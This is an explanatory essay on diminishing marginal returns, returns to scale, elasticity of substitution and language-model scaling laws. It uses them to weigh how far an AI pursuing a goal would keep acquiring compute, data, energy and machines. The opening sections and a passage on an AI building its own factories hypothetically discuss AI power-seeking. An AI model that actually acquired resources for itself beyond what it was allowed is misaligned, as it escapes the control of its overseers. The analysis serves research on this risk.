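# Diminishing returns to one input and returns to scaling all inputs together, for an AI acquiring resources

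## The question, and the economic terms it needs

In economics, diminishing returns occur when a producer keeps adding one input while holding the others fixed, and each addition increases output by less than the one before. For example, a farmer who keeps sending extra workers into the same field gets less extra grain from each. Returns to scale describe how output changes when the producer increases all inputs together, including land and tractors. Both ideas come up in discussions of artificial intelligence. AI developers depend heavily on one input, *compute* (roughly, the computing power of specialised chips), and some researchers expect that an advanced AI system pursuing a goal would try to obtain compute and other resources for itself.

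That expectation goes back to Stephen Omohundro and to Bostrom (2012), who argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that resources help with almost any goal. A later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), says that a little more time, physical security or computing power makes the system a little more likely to reach its goal. How large these gains are, and how fast they shrink, is a separate question. Thorstad (2026) similarly objects in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that showing that agents would pursue power does not show how much of it they would pursue.

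There are two competing answers to the question of how many resources an AI pursuing a goal would acquire. One is that it would soon have little reason to acquire more compute, because each addition helps less than the one before and eventually isn't worth the effort of getting. The other is that it would also buy data, energy and machines, in whatever proportions its work required, and so keep its returns from falling.

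Each answer has a counterpart in recent work on AI development, although that work concerns companies and economies, not an AI acting on its own account. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues that, for models that learn to predict the next piece of text from a fixed body of material, the gains in capability from raw compute shrink so far that even a company able to scale up exponentially faster than its rivals would eventually have little advantage. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also allow that a shortage of labour, compute or data could hold AI progress back. But they add a loop in which higher economic output pays for more compute and data collection, which might relieve the shortage. Whether these two claims conflict depends on some definitions.

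### One input at a time

A *production function* is a rule giving the most output obtainable from given amounts of inputs. Oregon State University's textbook chapter *Firms and Their Production Decisions* begins with a child's lemonade stand, where each cup takes one lemon, two cups of water, a tablespoon of sugar and ten minutes of work. A child who drops half the lemons produces less than the maximum the function gives.

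The *marginal product* of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it, with the other inputs unchanged. The same chapter gives the example of a factory that assembles tablet computers on a single conveyor belt. One worker assembles 6 tablets. Three workers assemble 44, because they can specialise, and the third of them adds 24. After that the line gets crowded. The fourth worker adds 15, the fifth 10 and the eighth only 4, while a ninth gets in the way and reduces total output from 88 to 86. The decline that begins with the fourth worker illustrates *diminishing marginal returns*, where each further unit of one input adds less output while the other inputs stay fixed. Marginal returns can rise at first, as they do here. Total output can also keep growing while marginal returns fall, and in this factory it grows until the ninth worker.

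The line gets crowded because the belt is a *fixed factor*, an input whose amount the producer cannot increase over the period considered. Whether an input is fixed depends on that period. If a second assembly line takes three months to install, the number of belts is fixed for decisions about next week but can change for decisions about next year. For the lemonade stand, the delay might be an hour's trip to buy another juicer.

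### All inputs together

*Returns to scale* describe how output changes when a producer multiplies all inputs by the same factor. They are constant if output rises by that factor, increasing if it rises by more and decreasing if it rises by less. A second lemonade stand on an equally busy street, with its own child, juicer and lemons, should sell as much as the first, so returns are constant. If two children at one larger stand can divide the squeezing and selling, they may produce more than twice as much as one child at the original stand, which would be increasing returns. A chain of two hundred stands that nobody supervises properly may sell less than two hundred times as much as the original, which would be decreasing returns. Osborne notes in *The theory of the firm and industry equilibrium* that a single production function can have increasing returns over one range of output and decreasing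 returns over another.

A small example shows how the two ideas fit together. Let $K$ be the number of machines, $L$ the number of workers and $Y$ the output, with

$$Y = K^{0.5}L^{0.5}$$

so that output is the square root of machines times the square root of workers. Economists call this form a Cobb-Douglas function, after Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas, who tested it against statistics from the late 1920s on. Doubling the machines alone gives

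$$(2K)^{0.5}L^{0.5} = 2^{0.5}K^{0.5}L^{0.5} \approx 1.41\,Y$$

and doubling both inputs gives

$$(2K)^{0.5}(2L)^{0.5} = 2^{0.5}\cdot 2^{0.5}\,K^{0.5}L^{0.5} = 2Y.$$

Teaching slides from Kent State University contain a grid of outputs that follows this pattern, starting from 1,000 units for one machine and one worker:

| Machines | Output with one worker | Added by the last machine | Output with one worker per machine |
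|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1,414 | 414 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 1,732 | 318 | 3,000 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 268 | 4,000 |
| 5 | 2,236 | 236 | 5,000 |
| 6 | 2,449 | 213 | 6,000 |

The sixth machine adds 213 units if one worker has to tend all six, but 1,000 if it comes with a sixth worker. The production function is the same in both cases. It has diminishing marginal returns to each input and constant returns to scale, so evidence of diminishing marginal returns does not refute constant returns to scale. An experiment in which more compute helps less and less, with data and everything else unchanged, corresponds to the column for one worker, while a claim about an AI that buys all its inputs together corresponds to the last column.

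Such an experiment does not support the claim about the last column either. Osborne writes that there is "no direct connection" between returns to scale and the way a marginal product changes. In his example, both inputs have exponents of 0.75. Doubling one input multiplies output by 1.68 and doubling both multiplies it by 2.83, so returns to scale are increasing even though each input has diminishing returns. An Oregon State University example has exponents of 0.45 for labour and 0.3 for capital, so doubling both inputs multiplies output by only 1.68. Returns to scale in a Cobb-Douglas function depend on whether the exponents sum to more than, less than or exactly one, and an experiment that varies only one input cannot determine that sum.

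Output can also grow without limit despite diminishing returns. In the table, one worker with four machines produces twice the original output, and with a hundred machines would produce ten times the original. Each equal gain in output takes more machines than the last, but this function has no upper limit, although some other functions do.

Instead of adding only machines, an operation can expand with a *balanced bundle*, which contains inputs in the proportions that give the most output for the money spent. For this function, the balanced bundle has equal numbers of machines and workers if they cost the same, and two workers per machine if a machine costs twice as much as a worker. The best proportions may change as the operation grows. If they do, multiplying every input by the same factor, as the definition of returns to scale requires, is no longer the cheapest way to expand.

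### Replacing one input with another, and using one input twice

The loss from neglecting an input depends on whether another input can replace it. Oregon State University describes a metal-stamping shop in which every machine needs exactly one operator, and each pair stamps 100 panels a day. Ten workers with eight machines produce 800 panels a day, and the two spare workers add nothing. At the lemonade stand, by contrast, either the electric juicer or the child can do the whole job alone. The juicer makes a gallon in half an hour, and the child makes one by hand in an hour.

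The *elasticity of substitution*, written σ, measures this. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. If operators' wages rise, the stamping shop still needs one operator per machine, so σ is zero. With the juicer σ is infinite, because a small change in price can move all the work from the child to the machine. In the Cobb-Douglas example σ is exactly one: when machines become one percent more expensive relative to workers, the cost-conscious firm uses about one percent fewer machines per worker. Economists call inputs complements when σ is below one and substitutes when it is above one. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* applies a more general formula, the CES function, to AI research. In this function σ can take other constant values, and output can approach a ceiling when one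 input stays fixed.

Some of the literature on AI and power skips this step. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) treats money, energy and compute as resources useful for any end, and concedes that this involves a good deal of idealisation. Money may come close to fitting that description, but chips and electricity look more like the stamping machine and its operator, because a chip can't compute without electricity.

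An expanding producer has to buy some inputs again but not others. A *rival* input serves one use at a time, and a *nonrival* input serves any number at once. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones 2004) gives a car as an example of a rival input, and the opening bars of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony and the design of a computer chip as examples of nonrival ones. A second chip factory needs its own buildings and workers, but it can use the same design as the first. The distinction does not exactly match the one between physical things and knowledge. A printed copy of the design is rival, and so is a scientist who has learned it, because she can work on only one project at a time.

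AI chips are rival, but a trained model's *weights*, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds, are nonrival because any number of machines can run copies of them at once. Running twice as many copies of a model takes twice as many chips but doesn't require training it again.

### What an AI operation uses

The main inputs of an AI operation are chips, energy, data, research labour and time. Writers do not always count them separately. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) defines compute as specialised chips together with the data centres and electricity that run them. Doubling compute in this sense means buying several inputs together, so a company that doubled its chips without securing more power would not have doubled its compute.

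Training, which creates the model, uses a different mix of inputs at each stage. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers and data workers first collect and clean an immense number of examples from across the internet, often by labour-intensive methods. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of chips process those examples over weeks or months, using electricity throughout, and the model gradually picks up the patterns in them. Post-training then adapts the model to particular uses. This stage needs only a moderate amount of compute but a great deal of human labour, though developers have begun to replace some of that labour with synthetic data (algorithm-generated examples).

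Running a finished model, called *inference*, takes chips and energy for every answer. The data are the user's question and any database the operator has connected to the model. Human labour plays a smaller part, mostly in monitoring and updating the system. Time matters more directly than it used to, because *reasoning systems*, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, solve harder problems by computing for longer on each one.

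Improving a model means finding methods that get more from the same chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues measure this progress by *algorithmic efficiency*, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. One simple measure is the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. That time fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Research labour supplies the ideas. Chips provide *experimental compute* to test those ideas and inference compute to run AI systems that take over part of the researchers' work. Data also help, since developers study users' feedback and performance figures to see what needs fixing.

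When AI systems do research, chips and electricity begin to substitute for research labour, so a list of inputs that separates the two becomes harder to apply. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this substitution with a fixed stock of human researchers and a fixed stock of physical compute, either of which can perform research tasks. In the model, compute only runs AI researchers. The model explicitly leaves out shortages of chips for training or experiments, which could still stop progress.

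The separate uses also compete because chips are rival, meaning that a chip can't run an experiment while it is being used to serve customers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) lists pre-training, mid-training, post-training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference and service to outside customers, and proposes that companies report how much computation each takes. An AI that acquired its own chips would face the same choice among uses, whatever its goal.

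A company can double its chips, power, data and staff within a year, but it can't double the time it has to use them. In economic terms, it has increased all inputs but one. Time acts as a fixed factor when some steps of the work must wait for the results of earlier ones.

Data pose a different problem because economists have not agreed on how to include them in a production function. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) lists as open questions at what point returns to data begin to diminish and whether compute or labour can replace data. Answering these questions directly would require company-level figures on training datasets, model performance and revenue, and no such figures are public.

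## Why returns fall when only one input grows

In the CES function (short for constant elasticity of substitution), the value of σ decides whether output merely slows down as one input grows or stops growing altogether. The function is

$$Y = \left(aK^{\rho} + (1-a)L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}.$$

$K$ is the input that stays fixed and $L$ is the input that grows. For an AI developer, $L$ might be chips and $K$ data. The weight $a$, between zero and one, sets the importance of $K$, and $\rho$, which is at most one, determines σ. It helps to measure each input as a multiple of its starting amount, because output then starts at one too.

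Returns to scale are constant whatever σ is. If both inputs grow by a factor $t$, a common factor $t^{\rho}$ comes out of the bracket and the outer exponent turns it into $t$:

$$\left(a(tK)^{\rho} + (1-a)(tL)^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho} = tY.$$

The value of σ matters only when the inputs grow at different rates. Suppose that $L$ grows and $K$ does not.

If σ is zero, the inputs are perfect complements, like the stamping machine and its operator, and extra $L$ adds nothing.

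If σ lies between zero and one, ρ is negative. A negative power of a large number is small, so the term $L^{\rho}$ shrinks towards zero as $L$ grows, and output approaches

$$\left(aK^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho} = a^{1/\rho}K.$$

Output therefore has a ceiling at $a^{1/\rho}$ times its starting level, however much $L$ the producer adds. Only more $K$ raises the ceiling.

If σ is exactly one, the function becomes Cobb-Douglas, $K^{a}L^{1-a}$, and there is no ceiling.

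If σ is above one, the marginal product of $L$ still falls, but only toward a floor of $(1-a)^{1/\rho}$. As it nears that floor, output grows nearly in proportion to $L$, and the fixed input hardly matters.

The table gives output as a multiple of its starting level, with $a = 0.5$. The column for σ = 0.83 corresponds to ρ = −0.2.

| $L$ multiplied by | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 | σ = 1.25 | Both inputs multiplied, any σ |
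|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.40 | 1.41 | 1.43 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 10.4 | 31.6 | 95.8 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 23.6 | 1,000 | 42,400 | 1,000,000 |
| Ceiling | 2 | 32 | none | none | none |

When σ is below one, output has a ceiling, but how much $L$ it takes to approach that ceiling depends on σ. Multiplying $L$ by ten brings output to nine tenths of its maximum if σ is 0.5, while multiplying it by a thousand brings output to only a third of its maximum if σ is 0.83. A σ below one therefore does not by itself show that an AI would soon have no reason to add compute.

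The columns diverge because σ determines how the effect of adding 1% more $L$ changes as $L$ grows. If each input earns its marginal product, 1% more $L$ raises output by about 1% times $L$'s share of total spending. That share starts at 50% in every column. After a thousandfold increase in $L$, it is still 50% when σ is 1, but it falls to 20% when σ is 0.83 and rises to 80% when σ is 1.25.

### The tasks that nobody improves

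The same result appears when the inputs are tasks. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, model an economy in which output depends on a continuous range of tasks, numbered from 0 to 1:

$$Y = A\left(\int_0^1 X_i^{\rho}\,di\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho < 0.$$

$X_i$ is the amount of task $i$ that gets done, and $A$ is the general level of technology. Machines do the automated tasks and people do the rest. Because ρ is negative, the tasks are complements, so the tasks done least limit total output.

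As machines accumulate, automated tasks become cheaper. Buyers don't buy enough more of them to offset the fall in price, so the share of total spending that goes to automated tasks shrinks and the share that goes to tasks left to people grows. The economist William Baumol described this pattern in 1967. Sectors with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while services with slow productivity growth expand. Each further improvement in farming then applies to a smaller part of the economy and raises total output by less.

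Aghion and colleagues also apply the model to research. If the automated share of research tasks stays fixed, the flow of new ideas eventually becomes proportional to the number of researchers, no matter how much equipment they have. With σ above one, equipment could eventually replace researchers entirely, and under fairly general conditions growth would become explosive even without further automation. They give this as one reason for treating σ below one as the natural case. Even with σ below one, the ceiling disappears if machines can do every task, because then no task stays fixed while the others grow.

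In the model in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), unlimited output of any share of tasks short of 100% still gives finite total output. Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if the set of automated tasks in American business had stayed as it was in 1950, while machines kept improving at their historical pace, almost all the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 (growth in output beyond what extra capital and labour explain) would have vanished. The estimate is weak evidence, since the paper is a preliminary draft that measures the automated share of tasks by asking ChatGPT.

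Their figures on computers are firmer, and computers are close to the input at issue here. Computers' share of American business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the boom of the late 1990s, then fell to about 3.0%, although computing power grew enormously throughout. If σ is below one, the share of a fast-growing input should fall. Charles Jones makes the point more simply in *AI and Our Economic Future*, noting that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desktop computers as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive.

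### How much more intelligence would speed up research

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested that people should ask about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) calculates these returns using a model of a laboratory that divides a fixed budget between machines and people. In the model, the laboratory's rate of progress depends on the share of research tasks that machines can do, how productive they are at those tasks, and how strongly the remaining tasks act as bottlenecks, which is measured by σ.

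At given prices, the rate of progress is initially proportional to the whole budget. Twice the money buys twice as much of every input and doubles the rate, so returns to scale are constant. Better machines alone do much less. Let $s$ be the share of the budget spent on machines. One percent more machine productivity raises the rate of progress by $s$ percent, and multiplying machine productivity by λ multiplies the rate by

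$$\eta = \left(1 - s + s\,\lambda^{-(1-\sigma)}\right)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}.$$

Jones takes $s$ to be about one third, since labour receives roughly two thirds of research spending in American and OECD statistics, and uses σ = 0.5 as his main example. Research then becomes 1.7 times as fast with machines ten times as productive, twice as fast with machines a hundred times as productive, and 2.25 times as fast with infinitely productive machines. The laboratory could also make research 2.25 times as fast by spending 2.25 times as much on every input.

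That limit of 2.25 is the product of two factors of 1.5. The first is the ceiling if the laboratory leaves its spending on people unchanged, which is $(2/3)^{-1} = 1.5$ with a weight of 2/3 on people and ρ = −1. The second arises because the machine tasks now cost nothing, so the laboratory can move the third of its budget it had spent on them to people, who then get 1.5 times as much done. Half of the acceleration, in this multiplicative sense, therefore comes from rebalancing the inputs.

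Infinite intelligence makes research 2.25 times as fast only if AI improves everything now counted as non-labour spending, including telescopes, centrifuges, buildings and electricity. If AI accounts for only half of those tasks, research becomes just 1.44 times as fast.

Taking over more kinds of task has a much larger effect. If infinitely productive machines leave people with a fraction $h$ of the tasks they do now, the multiple becomes

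$$\left(h(1-s)\right)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}.$$

Automating a quarter of human research tasks makes research at most 4 times as fast. Automating half raises the limit to 9 times, and automating nine tenths raises it to 225 times. The limit will therefore differ by field. Mathematics and software design consist almost entirely of thinking, so AI might take over nearly all of the work. Drug development and particle physics depend on experiments, which would remain bottlenecks. These multiples describe the initial jump in speed, and progress could slow again if new discoveries become harder to find.

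The value σ = 0.5 comes from a study by Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. Estimates for the median field were near this value, and σ appeared to be below one in every field. The study compared teams of different people, so applying its estimate to machines assumes that a weak machine holds back a project in the same way as a weak colleague.

### When physical inputs lag behind

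Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, draw the line between thinking and acting on the world. Their intelligence sector, $I$, covers work that people can do remotely. Their physical sector, $P$, covers everything that needs a body or a machine on the spot, including skilled work such as surgery and classroom teaching. Total output is

$$Y = \left(\tau P^{\rho} + (1-\tau)I^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho},$$

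which is the CES function again, with τ as the weight on the physical sector. If ρ is negative and $P$ stays fixed, output cannot exceed $\tau^{1/\rho}P$, however fast AI improves. Kording and Marinescu call this intelligence saturation. Better software can make a car factory waste less steel, but a factory that wastes nothing still needs steel to make a car.

In one simulation, AI takes over all intelligence work within five years, and the stock of AI capital (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) doubles every six months. Labour and physical capital stay fixed. Wages rise quickly and then level off because output levels off. In another simulation, σ is 1.33 and AI capital doubles every two years. Wages fall before automation is complete, but afterwards they rise without limit. The slower-growing AI has the larger effect in the long run because, in the second simulation, intelligence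 can substitute for physical production.

Output has a ceiling because ρ is negative, but the ceiling's height is largely a guess. Kording and Marinescu set σ at 0.6, a figure for capital and labour in American manufacturing, because nobody has directly measured substitution between intelligence and physical production. They chose τ = 0.2 to illustrate a particular path of wages. With these values, the ceiling is about 11 times the economy's output when $P$ and $I$ are equal. As τ rises from 0.10 to 0.35, the range they try, the ceiling falls from about 32 times that output to about 5 times.

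They also cite evidence that returns to intelligence are already falling. At its peak, information technology added at most one percentage point a year to economic growth. A Danish study found that workers who used chatbots saved about 3% of their time, and a 2024 survey put the saving across all American workers at 1.4%. These findings are consistent with a ceiling, but they fit the Cobb-Douglas function, which has no ceiling, equally well. The chatbot figures may also reflect early adoption more than any limit on what AI can do.

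Saturation also depends on $P$ staying fixed. If both sectors grow by the same factor, so does output. Kording and Marinescu treat the physical sector as nearly fixed because it grows slowly compared with the other sector. American capital input, for example, rose by 3.4% a year between 1987 and 2024. If robots replaced people in most physical work, Kording and Marinescu would redefine $P$ as whatever still needed people, and the ceiling would then depend on that. An AI that could build and run its own factories would increase $P$, but their simulations of fast AI growth assume that $P$ does not increase.

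### Whether σ stays the same

All these ceilings depend on a value of σ estimated under ordinary conditions, which may not hold when one input has grown a thousandfold. In the table, doubling $L$ multiplies output by 1.40, 1.41 or 1.43 as σ goes from 0.83 to 1.25, and few data sets are precise enough to distinguish these results. When $L$ grows a thousandfold, the same values of σ multiply output by 10, 32 and 96. AI capital that doubles every six months grows about a millionfold in ten years, so applying an estimate from manufacturing to it means extrapolating far beyond the conditions in which the estimate was made.

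Some evidence spans many orders of magnitude. Benjamin Jones points out that inverting the matrix for one large statistical regression would take him a lifetime by hand and takes his computer a minute, yet economics has not advanced nearly that fast. With two equally weighted tasks, unlimited improvement in one would raise output without limit if σ, the elasticity of substitution between them, were 1, but would only double output if σ were 0.5. The history of computing and the falling income share of computers both look much more like the second case.

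But that history concerns machines that were very good at a limited set of tasks. Jones and Tonetti distinguish the elasticity of substitution among tasks, σ, from the elasticity between capital and labour, which is higher whenever machines can take over tasks from people. AI could therefore make capital a much better substitute for labour even if tasks remained strict complements.

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) gives an example in which σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, changes abruptly. Capital can serve either as equipment for workers or as robots that replace them, and output is a Cobb-Douglas function of equipment and the work done by people or robots. While capital is scarce relative to workers, all of it goes into equipment and σ is one. As capital accumulates, labour becomes more valuable, until at some ratio of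 capital to workers it becomes profitable to build robots. From then on, capital and labour are perfect substitutes at the margin. An economist with data only from before that point would estimate σ correctly but make wrong predictions about what happens after it.

The elasticity could also fall. Kording and Marinescu think the intelligence tasks left to people will probably become harder to replace with automated ones as automation advances, especially if people keep a strong advantage in a few of them. Returns to further AI would then fall faster than today's estimates imply.

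## Training a model with more compute but the same data

Researchers who train language models can vary one input at a time and measure the effect, whereas economists have to infer σ for a whole economy from wages, prices and surveys. The researchers summarise their results in *scaling laws*, fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, its training data and the compute used to train it.

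A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. The *loss* measures its prediction error, and falls as the model gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. A model that gave equal probability to each of 32,000 possible tokens would have a loss of 10.4, the natural logarithm of 32,000. A loss of 1.94 means the model gives the right token a probability of about 14%, on a geometric average.

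### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. (Parameters are the same thing as weights.) They fitted the formula

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $L$ is the loss, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The first term, $E$, is the loss of an ideal predictor. Even that predictor makes errors, because earlier words rarely settle what the next one will be. The second term is the extra loss from a model too small to represent all the patterns in the text. The third is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. Together, the second and third terms make up the *reducible loss*, the part that more parameters and data could remove.

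The formula works as a production function with parameters and data as inputs and accurate prediction as output. Compute enters indirectly. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so total compute is

$$C \approx 6ND.$$

If the data are fixed and the model reads each token once, the developer can use extra compute only to train a larger model. A larger model shrinks the second term but doesn't change the third, so the loss can't fall below $E + B/D^{\beta}$ however much compute the developer adds.

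Earlier advice put much less weight on data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and others concluded that a developer with ten times as much compute should make the model 5.5 times as large but train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed part of the disagreement to Kaplan's group having planned every training run for the same number of tokens. Measurements taken partway through those runs made training on fewer tokens look worse than it was.

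The researchers tested their advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This used about as much compute as training Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, and Chinchilla did better on a large range of tests.

The 2022 coefficients were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the training runs from a published chart and refitted the same formula.

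| | $E$ | $A$ | $\alpha$ | $B$ | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, as printed | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
| 2024 refit | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

One of the 2022 paper's lead authors later confirmed that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 also inflated the data term by about 13% for a data set of 100 billion tokens. The original coefficients imply that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla used 20. The refit gives about 20, which agrees with two other methods in the 2022 paper.

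The refitted formula predicts a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. A model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would have needed about 2.2 trillion parameters and eight times Gopher's compute to match Chinchilla's loss.

### Parameters and data as complements

The two exponents in the refit are nearly equal. If they are exactly equal, the reducible loss $R$ is $AN^{-\alpha} + BD^{-\alpha}$, and raising it to the power $-1/\alpha$ gives

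$$R^{-1/\alpha} = \left(AN^{-\alpha} + BD^{-\alpha}\right)^{-1/\alpha}.$$

The right-hand side is a CES function with ρ = −α, so

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{1+\alpha}.$$

With α = 0.34, σ is about 0.75, so parameters and data are complements. The negative power turns a low loss into a high output, but it doesn't change which combinations of parameters and data give the same loss. σ is therefore the same however one converts loss into output, whereas returns to scale depend on the conversion.

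If α and β differ, σ varies from point to point but stays between $1/(1+\alpha)$ and $1/(1+\beta)$. That range is 0.75 to 0.78 for the 2022 coefficients and 0.73 to 0.74 for the refitted ones, so refitting hardly affects this conclusion.

The choice of formula matters more. In the Chinchilla law, an extra parameter removes the same amount of loss whether the model has seen a little text or a lot. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, checked this against two sets of training runs, one of 404 and one of 134, and found that extra parameters generally helped more when there were more data. They propose

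$$L = \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{k} + E,$$

which reduces to the Chinchilla law when $k$ is 1. Their estimates of $k$ ran from 0.31 to 0.45. For three runs much larger than those used in the fit to their own 134-run set, the average prediction error fell from 5.2% with the Chinchilla law to 0.7% with the new one.

The outer exponent $k$ leaves the expression for σ unchanged, but the fitted α and β change. On the larger set of runs they are 0.32 and 0.39, which puts σ between 0.72 and 0.76. On the smaller set they are 0.73 and 0.63, which puts σ at about 0.6. However, on the original Chinchilla measurements the new formula was about as accurate as the old one. The evidence for complements is therefore good, but the estimate of σ varies with the runs used and is not always near 0.75.

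A stricter view is that σ is zero. *Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as the gradual coverage of separate patterns, from the most common to the rarest. A small model can't hold the rare patterns, and a small data set may not contain them. In this theory, the larger of these two shortages sets the reducible loss, up to a constant factor, so extra parameters barely reduce it while data are the bottleneck. It's hard to distinguish this from the additive law using very unbalanced models, because one term then dominates in both. The derivation assumes that patterns are independent, which is a considerable simplification for language.

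### How fast data must grow

For a given amount of compute, the loss is lowest when

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

At this point, one percent more parameters would reduce the loss by as much as one percent more data. Either change costs one percent more compute, so the developer has nothing to gain by shifting compute from one to the other. Combining the condition with $C = 6ND$ gives

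$$N \propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}, \qquad D \propto C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}.$$

When α and β are equal, both exponents are one half. A hundredfold increase in compute should therefore go into a model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much text. The three methods in the 2022 paper gave data exponents of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.54, and the refit gives 0.49. The exponents that Videau and colleagues fitted to all of their runs imply 0.45 on one set and 0.54 on the other, so the square root is a fair approximation under their formula too. Besiroglu and colleagues also mention a finding by the developers of the DeepSeek models that the best ratio of tokens to parameters is lower when the data are better.

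The balanced mix of compute and data changes with scale. If a developer multiplied both by ten, the model would stay the same size, since $N = C/(6D)$, and the developer would have too much data for a model that size. To keep the inputs balanced, compute has to grow as the square of the data.

### A worked example

The table shows the loss that each set of coefficients predicts when a developer starts with Chinchilla's size and data and adds either parameters alone or parameters and data together.

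| | Compute | 2022 coefficients | 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1 | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| 100 times the parameters, same data | 100 | 1.871 | 1.909 |
| Unlimited parameters, same data | unlimited | 1.853 | 1.892 |
| 10 times the parameters and 10 times the data | 100 | 1.814 | 1.886 |
| 100 times the parameters and 100 times the data | 10,000 | 1.752 | 1.848 |
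| Unlimited parameters and data | unlimited | 1.690 | 1.817 |

With the rounded 2022 coefficients, using ten times the parameters and ten times the data beats using unlimited parameters on the original data by 0.039. With the refit, the advantage is only 0.006. The unrounded 2022 coefficients give 0.029, so most of the difference comes from the refit, not rounding.

The gap nearly disappears because the refit implies that Chinchilla's parameters and data were already almost perfectly balanced. The data term contributes 0.075 to its loss and the parameter term 0.081, so a developer could remove about half of the reducible loss by adding parameters alone. Under the 2022 coefficients, the data term is 0.163 and the parameter term is 0.083, which implies that the model was short of data and would gain more from additional text than from additional parameters.

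With the 2022 coefficients, quadrupling both parameters and data, which takes 16 times the compute, lowers the loss as much as unlimited parameters would on fixed data. With the refit, matching that limit takes about eight times as much of each, or about 60 times the compute. Scaling both inputs further lowers the loss below what adding parameters alone can reach.

In the refit, a hundredfold increase in compute removes 42% of the reducible loss if the developer uses it all to add parameters, and 56% if the developer splits it between parameters and data. These figures are extrapolations, since the largest models in the original experiments had about 16 billion parameters.

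### Reading the same text again

So far the model has read each token only once. A developer who has run out of new text can also spend compute on further passes, or *epochs*, through the old text.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to measure how much repeated passes over the same data help. A few passes worked almost as well as training on new data. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on four passes over 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on a single pass over 178 billion different tokens.

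Later repeats were worth less. For $U$ unique tokens and $r$ repeats after the first pass, they estimate the equivalent amount of fresh data as

$$D' = U + U r^{*}\left(1 - e^{-r/r^{*}}\right),$$

with $r^{*}$ equal to about 15. Four passes are then worth 3.7 times the original data, sixteen passes are worth 10.5 times, and no number of passes is worth more than 16 times. If that limit held at Chinchilla's scale, repetition could at best reduce the data term in the refit from 0.075 to 0.027. Compute can therefore stand in for data to a considerable extent, but with a ceiling of its own.

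The formula underestimates the loss from heavy repetition because it allows extra passes to be useless but never harmful. In practice a model can *overfit*, learning the peculiarities of its training text and getting worse at predicting anything else. Muennighoff and colleagues observed this when training on 100 million unique tokens. They got the best results with roughly 7,000 times the compute of a balanced single pass, but beyond some point the loss rose again.

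Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, model the damage directly. They count repeated tokens as if they were new and then add a penalty, which in its simplest form is

$$P\, r\,\frac{N}{U}.$$

The penalty grows with the number of repeats and with the model's size relative to its unique data. In the experiments, which used models of up to 1 billion parameters and up to 16 passes, the penalty grew faster than in proportion to $r$, so each further pass added a larger penalty than the one before.

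They also trained models using the sizes and numbers of passes that different laws predict to be best. On 500 million unique tokens, they doubled the compute from $10^{19}$ to $2\times10^{19}$ operations and measured *perplexity*, the exponential of the loss. Under the Chinchilla law, which treats repeated tokens as new, the extra compute went to a larger model and 10 passes instead of 8, and perplexity worsened from 18.95 to 20.44. Perplexity also worsened under the 2023 formula, from 18.65 to 19.34. It improved only under their own law, from 18.48 to 17.73, with a much larger model of 2.2 billion parameters trained for three passes.

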